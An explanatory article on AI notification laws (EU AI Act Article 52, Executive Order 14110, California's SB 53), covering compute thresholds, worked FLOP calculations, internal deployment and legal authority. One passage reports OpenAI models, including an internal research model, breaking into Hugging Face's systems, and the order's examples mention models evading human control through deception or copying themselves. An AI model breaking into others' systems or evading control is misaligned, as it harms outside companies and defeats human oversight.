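# Mandatory notification of advanced AI models: the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110, California's SB 53 and the comparison with arms control declarations

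## What is a mandatory notification rule, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A mandatory notification rule is a law that requires a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to tell an authority that a specified event has happened or will happen. The event is usually the training of a very large model. The European Union, the United States government and the state of California have all written rules of this kind, or close to it, since 2023. Until then, officials mostly learned about new models from developers' own publicity, as everyone else did, which works only as long as developers want attention.

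In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, said that he had altered the DNA of human embryos and that twin girls had been born, the first gene-edited babies. Marchione, who interviewed him for the Associated Press, wrote that he had two genetics companies and had applied for patents on his methods. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) reported that he had commissioned an opinion poll and hired an American public-relations professional. His team predicted in an ethics statement that the work would surpass in vitro fertilisation, whose developer had won a Nobel Prize. Thirteen months after the announcement, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Yicai Global's *He Jiankui Gets 3 years for Illegal Human Embryo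 Gene-Editing* (2019). The court ruled that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", as Scientific American's *CRISPR Babies Scientist Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* reported.

This was a self-revealing breach, one that becomes known because whoever broke the rule announces it. MIT Technology Review did publish first, from trial documents that had appeared online that month, and He Jiankui declined to comment when its reporter telephoned. But the Associated Press followed within hours with a full account, and Undark (2018) pointed out that the AP had clearly known the details for some time. No inspector discovered the breach, and the earlier story brought a planned announcement forward by a few days.

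Breaches that offenders reveal themselves are easy to police, but the offender chooses when to reveal them. He Jiankui gave official notice of his work only on 8 November 2018, in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, although some of the trial documents were dated as early as March 2017. Staff at some of the hospitals involved did not know what the research was. The registry rejected the application over gaps in the consent process and the research design, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*, but too late to prevent the pregnancy. A scientist who did the same work quietly, for paying clients and with no interest in credit, would have released no video and given no interviews. That breach would not appear in any count of known breaches, so such a count is a poor guide to the total. A prison sentence also gives the next researcher a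 reason to stay silent.

AI developers have their own reasons to publicize their models. Customers will not pay for a model they have not heard of, investors put money into companies that appear to be ahead, and researchers like to work where the strongest models are. A record score on a well-known test also brings prestige. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from launch posts without requiring developers to report anything.

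When disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides its terms. It usually discloses a model at launch, when it is too late for anyone to ask for precautions during training. It can publish flattering test scores and leave out how much computing power the model took. It can also say nothing, and its commercial reasons to disclose are much weaker for a model it does not sell. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model available only inside the company that developed it.

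Such models can affect outsiders. In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally, as Andrš (2026) noted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had to wait for OpenAI to disclose the break-in and learned of it from a company blog post.

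A notification rule takes some of these choices away from the developer. Lawmakers also want the information to guide later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the paper, California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later policy can use.

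### The five parts of a notification rule

Any notification rule can be described in five parts. The EU's rule, from the European Commission's *Article 52*, is the example here.

- The trigger is the fact that starts the duty. In the EU it is chiefly a level of computing power used in training. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities", which each developer would have to interpret for itself.
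- The deadline is the time allowed. EU developers have two weeks at most, and the clock can start before the event, once it becomes known that a model will meet the condition.
- The content is what the notice has to say. The EU asks for the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.
- The recipient is the body that gets the notice, here the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A notice to an authority can contain trade secrets that a company would never put on its website.
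- The penalty is what a developer risks by staying silent or misreporting. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the ceiling as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Other legal duties resemble mandatory notification. A duty to publish lets anyone check the developer's statement, but the developer will leave out whatever it can lawfully keep from competitors. An incident report goes to an authority and can be described by the same five parts, but it is required only after a model has caused harm or near-harm, whereas a notice of a new model can arrive before anything has gone wrong.

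California's law combines several of these duties. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework and post a report before releasing a new model. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and report critical safety incidents.

A licence differs more sharply from a notification rule, because the developer must wait for permission instead of carrying on once it has told the authority. In the EU, notification leads to the model being classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the legal class for the most capable general models, which brings further duties. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before it trains or launches a model, although the Commission has a separate enforcement power to restrict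 a model's access to the market. California has no licence either. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no law there sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Of the three measures, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are still in force. The EU AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so companies no longer report under it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence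 Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Why the trigger is training compute

All three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine which models they cover. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The executive order used 10^26, ten times as much, and so does SB 53.

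This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs do not keep every chip at full speed, so they need more chips or more time. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of the computing alone at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, on what they call a rather optimistic assumption about prices.

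They give six reasons for using training compute in law. It tracks a model's capabilities, and through them its risks. It is easy to calculate. A developer cannot easily reduce it to escape the rule without weakening the model. The developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. Because it rises with cost, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

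The fourth reason may matter most for a notification rule, because compute is known in advance, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. According to the passage of the AI Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can tell before it ends that a model will cross the threshold. The passage adds that early notice is especially useful for models that developers plan to release openly, since compliance may be harder to secure after release.

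The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only loosely linked to risk. Compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, that fit predicts what the model can do, and what it can do is a guide to the harm it might cause. Each of these links is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms weaken the connection further, because they let a later model match an earlier one with less compute. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. At that pace, a fixed threshold that catches only the leaders in one year will soon catch many of their followers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, another part of the Act's preamble, the threshold should change over time and benchmarks of capability should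 supplement it.

Sources also disagree about which computing to count. Recital 111 includes everything done to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run. They argue that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that a fresh count for every fine-tuned version would burden many companies. Yet they also cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Their case for counting only pre-training therefore weakens if developers move a large share of their computing into other stages.

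Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should work as a first filter. Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, with the exception of a few precautions. Notification is a small burden on a developer, so it matters little if the filter catches some harmless models. Closer study can then show what safeguards each model needs. EU law already takes this approach with online platforms, requiring a risk assessment for any that pass 45 million monthly users without treating that number as proof of harm.

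### Notifying a lawful act and confessing a breach

Crossing a compute threshold is therefore not an offence. Training above 10^25 FLOP is lawful in the EU, and training above 10^26 was lawful under the executive order and is lawful under SB 53, so a company that reports such a model is not admitting wrongdoing. The notice may still be unwelcome, since it brings extra duties and official attention. In the EU, the developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

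A company breaches these notification rules by failing to notify, and a public launch sometimes exposes the failure. If a company launches a model that plainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and the Commission has received no notice, the Commission can see that the notice is missing and classify the model on its own initiative. A model that is only used inside the company has no launch to reveal the missing notice.

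A notification requirement would work differently if it were tied to a prohibition. Suppose a legislature banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP and required developers to report any run above that threshold. The form, deadline and compute calculation could all be the same as today's, but a developer who filed would be giving the authority proof of an offence. Failing to file would be a second offence, but the developer might escape punishment for both.

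He Jiankui's registry entry came close to a notice of this second kind, and he filed it long after he had begun. The parallel is imperfect because the rule he broke was less clear than a ban. MIT Technology Review described a 2003 ministerial guidance to fertility clinics that prohibited such pregnancies but might not have had the force of law. He was eventually convicted of illegal medical practice. He may not have thought of the entry as a confession. Incident reports under the AI laws fall between the two kinds of notice, because an accident need not involve a breach, but an honest report of one may show that the company neglected a duty.

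## What must a developer tell the European Commission, and when?

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training its model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 FLOP. The notice can be very short, but it must give the figure and explain how the developer calculated it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rule. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them takes a legal risk.

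### Which models need a notice

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the leading models of the day. Because nobody can test for that before training, the Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

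A developer must notify the Commission only if its model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one of its examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech. By the same reasoning, a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather and not have to notify the Commission.

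Under the guidelines, a developer currently has to notify the Commission only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or heavily modifies a model already in the systemic-risk class. A developer that matched the leading models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to give notice, although the Commission could still decide to put its model in the class.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider (the Act's word for the responsible developer) of a new model if the changes take more than a third of the compute that went into the original. It must then send its own notice. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission expects few modifications to be that large for now.

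The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after a large pre-training run, including fine-tuning and updates after launch, as part of the life of the same model. One notice can cover several commercial releases. Article 52 alone does not oblige the developer to tell the Commission if a later release is much more capable than the first.

### What counts towards the threshold

The Commission takes the broad view of compute in the Act's preamble. Developers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

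| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training |
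| | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something |

A developer must count the compute used to generate data it later discards, if it had to generate that data to find the good examples. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The exception for parent models could matter a good deal because of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This can give the smaller model abilities that would otherwise take far more compute to produce. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, keep it in-house and sell only a distilled version that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would fall below the threshold. Whether the company had to notify the Commission of the large model would depend on how far the Act covers models kept in-house, which is in dispute.

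Developers can choose how to make the estimate, provided that in their best judgement it is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two common methods. One works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed they reach.

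The other method works from the model's design. For many large language models the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. For every token, the computer runs the model forwards to produce a prediction, then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. The two passes together take about six operations per parameter. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

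### A worked example

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and a plan to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be about 2.5 × 10^25. Training takes 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, so the model passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through the run.

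Suppose the developer uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and they average half of that, the rate the Commission assumes in its sample calculations. The run takes about 84 days, and the model crosses the threshold after 23 days. Suppose also that the developer settles its plan and makes its estimate on 1 February, and starts training on 1 March.

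- By 15 February the Commission should have the notice, because the developer has known since 1 February that the model will cross the threshold.
- On about 24 March the model crosses 10^25 FLOP.
- On about 24 May training ends.

If the two weeks ran from the date the model crossed the threshold, the notice would not be due until 7 April, more than seven weeks later. Under the guidelines, a developer that has planned the run cannot wait that long, and developers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. The test is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold.

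The developer still has some influence over the date. If it made its estimate on 28 February, the day before training began, the two weeks would end on 14 March, with the run under way but the threshold not yet crossed. With 100,000 chips, the run would last only about eight days, so a notice sent at the last moment would arrive after training had finished. The Commission could object to such a delay because Article 52 requires notice "without delay", with two weeks only as the outer limit. A developer that had reserved 100,000 chips a month earlier would also find it hard to claim that it had not known what they were for.

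A developer can also cross the threshold without having planned to. If the same developer had intended to use only 3 trillion tokens, its estimate would have been 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would not have had to notify the Commission. It would still have had to track its compute use throughout training and any further development of the model. If it then decided to continue to 5 trillion tokens, the total would rise to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks would start when it made that decision.

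The 30% margin matters most when a developer's estimate is just below the threshold. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might actually use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The model in the example takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, far below the 10^26 threshold that Executive Order 14110 used and SB 53 uses. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

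The notice would give the figure to two significant digits, "3.6 × 10^25 FLOP", and describe the method behind it, including any approximations. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. It does not require the developer to state the model's purpose, capabilities, training location or sale date. The Commission also relies on the developer's own calculation. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups noted that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

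### Arguing that a model is an exception

A developer can contest the classification in its notice, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

The developer can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. To do so, it should supply benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and number of parameters, and the tools the model is likely to use. A developer that contests the classification therefore discloses much more than one that accepts it.

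The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises as the leading models improve, so a model only slightly above 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of being excluded from the class over time. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The developer can also argue that a model with high-impact capabilities nonetheless presents no systemic risk, but it cannot base that argument on the safeguards it has put in place. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still carries the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage it.

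Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and give the developer access to the file and a chance to respond. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a developer that did nothing while waiting may already be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must then notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it turns out that the Commission relied on incorrect or misleading information.

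### What happens when nobody notifies

When the Commission designates a model that the developer should have reported but did not, it can also fine the developer for the missing notice. Staying silent does not delay the developer's duties, which apply from the moment the model met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to the Commission, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the results of capability tests, the number of users, how easily the model scales and what tools it can use. In answers to companies' questions about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of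 tools can be decisive. This power covers part of what a compute threshold alone would miss, since a distilled model might need little compute and still be highly capable.

In these cases the developer has done nothing wrong, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

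### Confidential notices and a public list

Developers send their notices to a dedicated mailbox at the AI Office, and the Act does not require the Commission to publish them. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public safety and security. A developer can therefore report a training run without revealing it to competitors.

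Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list had been found by early December 2026. The Commission's page on Article 52 repeats this duty but does not link to a list. The number of notices is not publicly known either.

The European Commission has probably received some notices. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and discussed their risk management with them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. The AI Office must therefore have its own view of which companies develop such models,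 based on notices, launch announcements or both.

A published list might not include every model, because a company might ask the Commission to leave out the name of one it had not yet launched, arguing that the model's existence was a trade secret. Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission expected developers to notify it by 16 August 2025 of models that they had trained or were planning to train as of 2 August 2025 and meant to launch later.

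### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission learns much more from developers that have signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code as a way for developers to show they meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it in August 2025.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to models with systemic risk. As the law firm Steptoe explains, signatories must write a framework describing how they assess and limit such risks, and they must notify the AI Office of it. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and keep that report up to date. They promise to report serious incidents too, as the Act itself requires.

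*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the model report must describe how the signatory has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also outline the techniques and resources the signatory plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. An Article 52 notice contains none of this. The notice should reach the Commission before training, when there is still time to ask questions but little to examine. The report is far more detailed but arrives close to launch, after the developer has paid for the training.

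The Code also affects how closely the AI Office watches a company. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine to reflect commitments the company has carried out. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Every developer whose model crosses the threshold must still notify the Commission, whether or not it has signed.

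### Powers and fines since August 2026

The duty to notify carried no penalty in its first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, although the Commission could already designate models. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) judged that the new enforcement powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission played down the change and said that informal talks with developers would remain its preferred first step.

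If talks fail, the AI Office can now use four powers:

- It can demand information and documents. Refusing such a request is itself an offence for which the Commission can fine a company, as Stan reported.
- It can require access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it from the EU market.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

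The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for failing to notify. Notifying also brings duties to evaluate the model, limit its risks and secure it against theft. A developer deciding whether to stay silent would therefore weigh the fine, and the chance of getting caught, against the work those duties involve as well as the small effort of sending a compute estimate.

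The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### Models that never leave the company

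Companies often use their leading models internally for months before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. If the developer intends to launch the model in the EU, the developer's duties already apply during that time. Lawyers disagree about whether they apply to models that a company uses itself and never intends to launch.

The argument that the Act exempts models a company keeps to itself rests on the wording of Article 2, which sets out whom the Act covers. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface and other software. Article 2 covers companies that place a system on the market or "put it into service", which includes a company's own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a company that keeps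 a model to itself has not placed it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo sets out both sides and finds one argument for coverage more persuasive than the others. It relies on recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, and has four steps:

1. Companies seldom use a bare model. An internal coding assistant, for example, needs an interface, access to the company's code and permission to run programs.
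2. A model combined with such components is an AI system.
3. A company that gives its staff in the EU access to the system has put it into service, because the definition includes own use in the Union.
4. Under recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

If this is right, few internal models of any practical use would fall outside the Act. But the same recital makes an exception. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes, those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and they do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception holds even where all four steps are met. If so, a model that meets them comes under the Act only if the company's use of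 it falls outside the exception.

Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes making a model available for use in the developer's own business. EU deforestation law defines commercial activity in a similar way. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, although the Act uses both terms.

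The Commission's rules cover some models that developers use only internally. Its guidelines and *General FAQ* treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens customers' requests to a chatbot would probably meet this test, and one that only drafts the minutes of staff meetings would probably not. It is harder to classify a model that helps to build the company's next commercial model. The company could argue that its engineers would have managed without it, only more slowly. The Commission could reply that the product on sale would not exist in its present form without the internal model.

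A company might also rely on the research exemption. Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any system or model specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads both narrowly. The exemption for testing would end once the company starts using the model internally, and the exemption for scientific research would cover only models with no other purpose. On that reading, a model that also handles legal work or writes code for products would not qualify as a research model. A model that only runs AI experiments is a stronger candidate, but the Commission might still question whether work on a company's next product is "scientific" research.

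A developer's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if it takes place in the Union, and Pistillo finds it unclear how regulators will interpret that condition. The Act can also cover a system that a company runs abroad if people use its output in the EU. An American developer might therefore be covered if its European staff worked with the results of a research system in California. It would have a better case for exemption if it kept both the system and its results away from its European offices.

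The break-in at Hugging Face is a practical example of the dispute, because it involved a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the word "research" covers its model. The Commission could answer that a model that enters another company's systems may affect the rights of people outside the developer.

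Whether a developer must notify the European Commission depends largely on what it says it intends to do with the model. The Commission says the notice covers models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans a large run for internal use, or says it has not yet decided whether to launch, could argue that no notice is due until it decides to launch. In the worked example, the notice due on 15 February might then arrive months after training had ended, or never. The Commission would also have weaker penalties to threaten. An order to withdraw the model would have little effect if the model was never on the market, so the fine would be the main penalty.

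## What did US Executive Order 14110 require companies to report?

Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to tell the US government about their plans to train very large models, the security around those models and the results of safety tests. It also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. President Biden signed the order, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duties, all in section 4.2, required much more than the short notice that the EU asks for. But they lasted less than 15 months, and the Commerce Department carried out one survey of companies under them.

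### What section 4.2 covered

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception. As in the EU, a model with safeguards still counted.

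Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training that was under way or planned, and the physical security and cybersecurity around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameter values it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

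The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself, so a company that had run few tests would have had little to report.

The order set temporary thresholds for training compute of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Biological models tend to be much smaller than language models, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the higher threshold. A company with 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10^23 operations in under six hours and 10^26 in about 234 days.

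Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power, even if they only rented the machines to others. A company with 50,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, but it would have had to report a training run of 10^26 operations, which the cluster could have completed in about 47 days at half its peak speed.

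Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report the identity of any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government would have learned of these runs from the provider, without depending on the developer's honesty.

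### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to make these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that industry could supply what national defence required. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses this power to survey industries on topics such as staffing, finances and supply chains. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

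Critics said the order stretched the act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepts that section 705 is worded broadly but argues that the president can use it only to carry out the act's own purposes. In Mehra's view, these concern the supply of goods and services critical to national defence. Past presidents had used the act to increase mining of strategic minerals and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to obtain ventilators and speed up vaccine production. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thinks the reports seemed better suited to preparing future regulation than to protecting any defence supply.

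Mehra expected trouble in court for two reasons. A federal appeals court had held, in a case about a different statute, that an executive order needs a clear "nexus" with the purposes of the law behind it. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, judges are also reluctant to find that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political significance unless it clearly said so. Mehra suggested that the cost of compliance might be large enough to bring in this doctrine, but gave no figure. BIS had estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported, which is little work for any company able to pay for a 10^26-operation training run.

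Bullock's reply first cites the text of the act. Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" several times, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes with no direct link to military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Section 705 contains no rule that a survey can happen only once. BIS argued more practically that makers of aircraft and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

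Mehra's evidence about the order's purpose is weak, because the passages quoted to show that the reports were about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content come from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2's own stated purpose is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, "including for the national defense". However, a question about whether a model can copy itself is odd in a survey of industrial supply, and Bullock acknowledges that earlier surveys were mostly one-off studies. Unease about section 705 also long predates the order. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using it in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on people who own and work in American businesses.

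The two writers disagree less than it first appears. Mehra thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. A narrower order with a better-documented link to defence might therefore have answered much of the objection. President Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on this use of the Defense Production Act or on the constitutional limits on compelled disclosure.

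### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Such a survey reaches only companies the agency already knows about, whereas a notification rule requires each company to come forward.

BIS proposed a rule of that second kind in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. A company would have had to email BIS if it was carrying out a covered activity or planned to do so within the next six months. The emails would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from its reply and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

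The proposed thresholds differed slightly from the temporary ones in the order.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
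| Network connecting the machines | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the machines | In a single data centre | No such condition |

The order counted all the computing used to train a model, while the proposed rule referred to a "training run" above the threshold. BIS included fine-tuning in its definition of training but did not say whether a company had to add up separate runs on the same model. A company could have argued that it did not have to report a run of 8 × 10^25 operations followed by another of 3 × 10^25.

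In other ways the proposed rule was broader than the EU's. It would have applied to any training run above the threshold, so a company would have had to report a very large weather model. It would also have applied whether or not the company meant to sell the model, which would have avoided the EU's dispute over models kept in-house.

The fixed reporting dates could have delayed notices. Suppose a company decided on 1 February to start a run of just over 10^26 operations on 1 March, using 100,000 H100s at half speed. The run would end on about 24 March, but the company's next notice would not be due until 15 April. Under the EU's two-week limit, the notice would be due by 15 February. In practice, a company would usually plan such a large run months ahead and so have to include it in an earlier quarterly notice.

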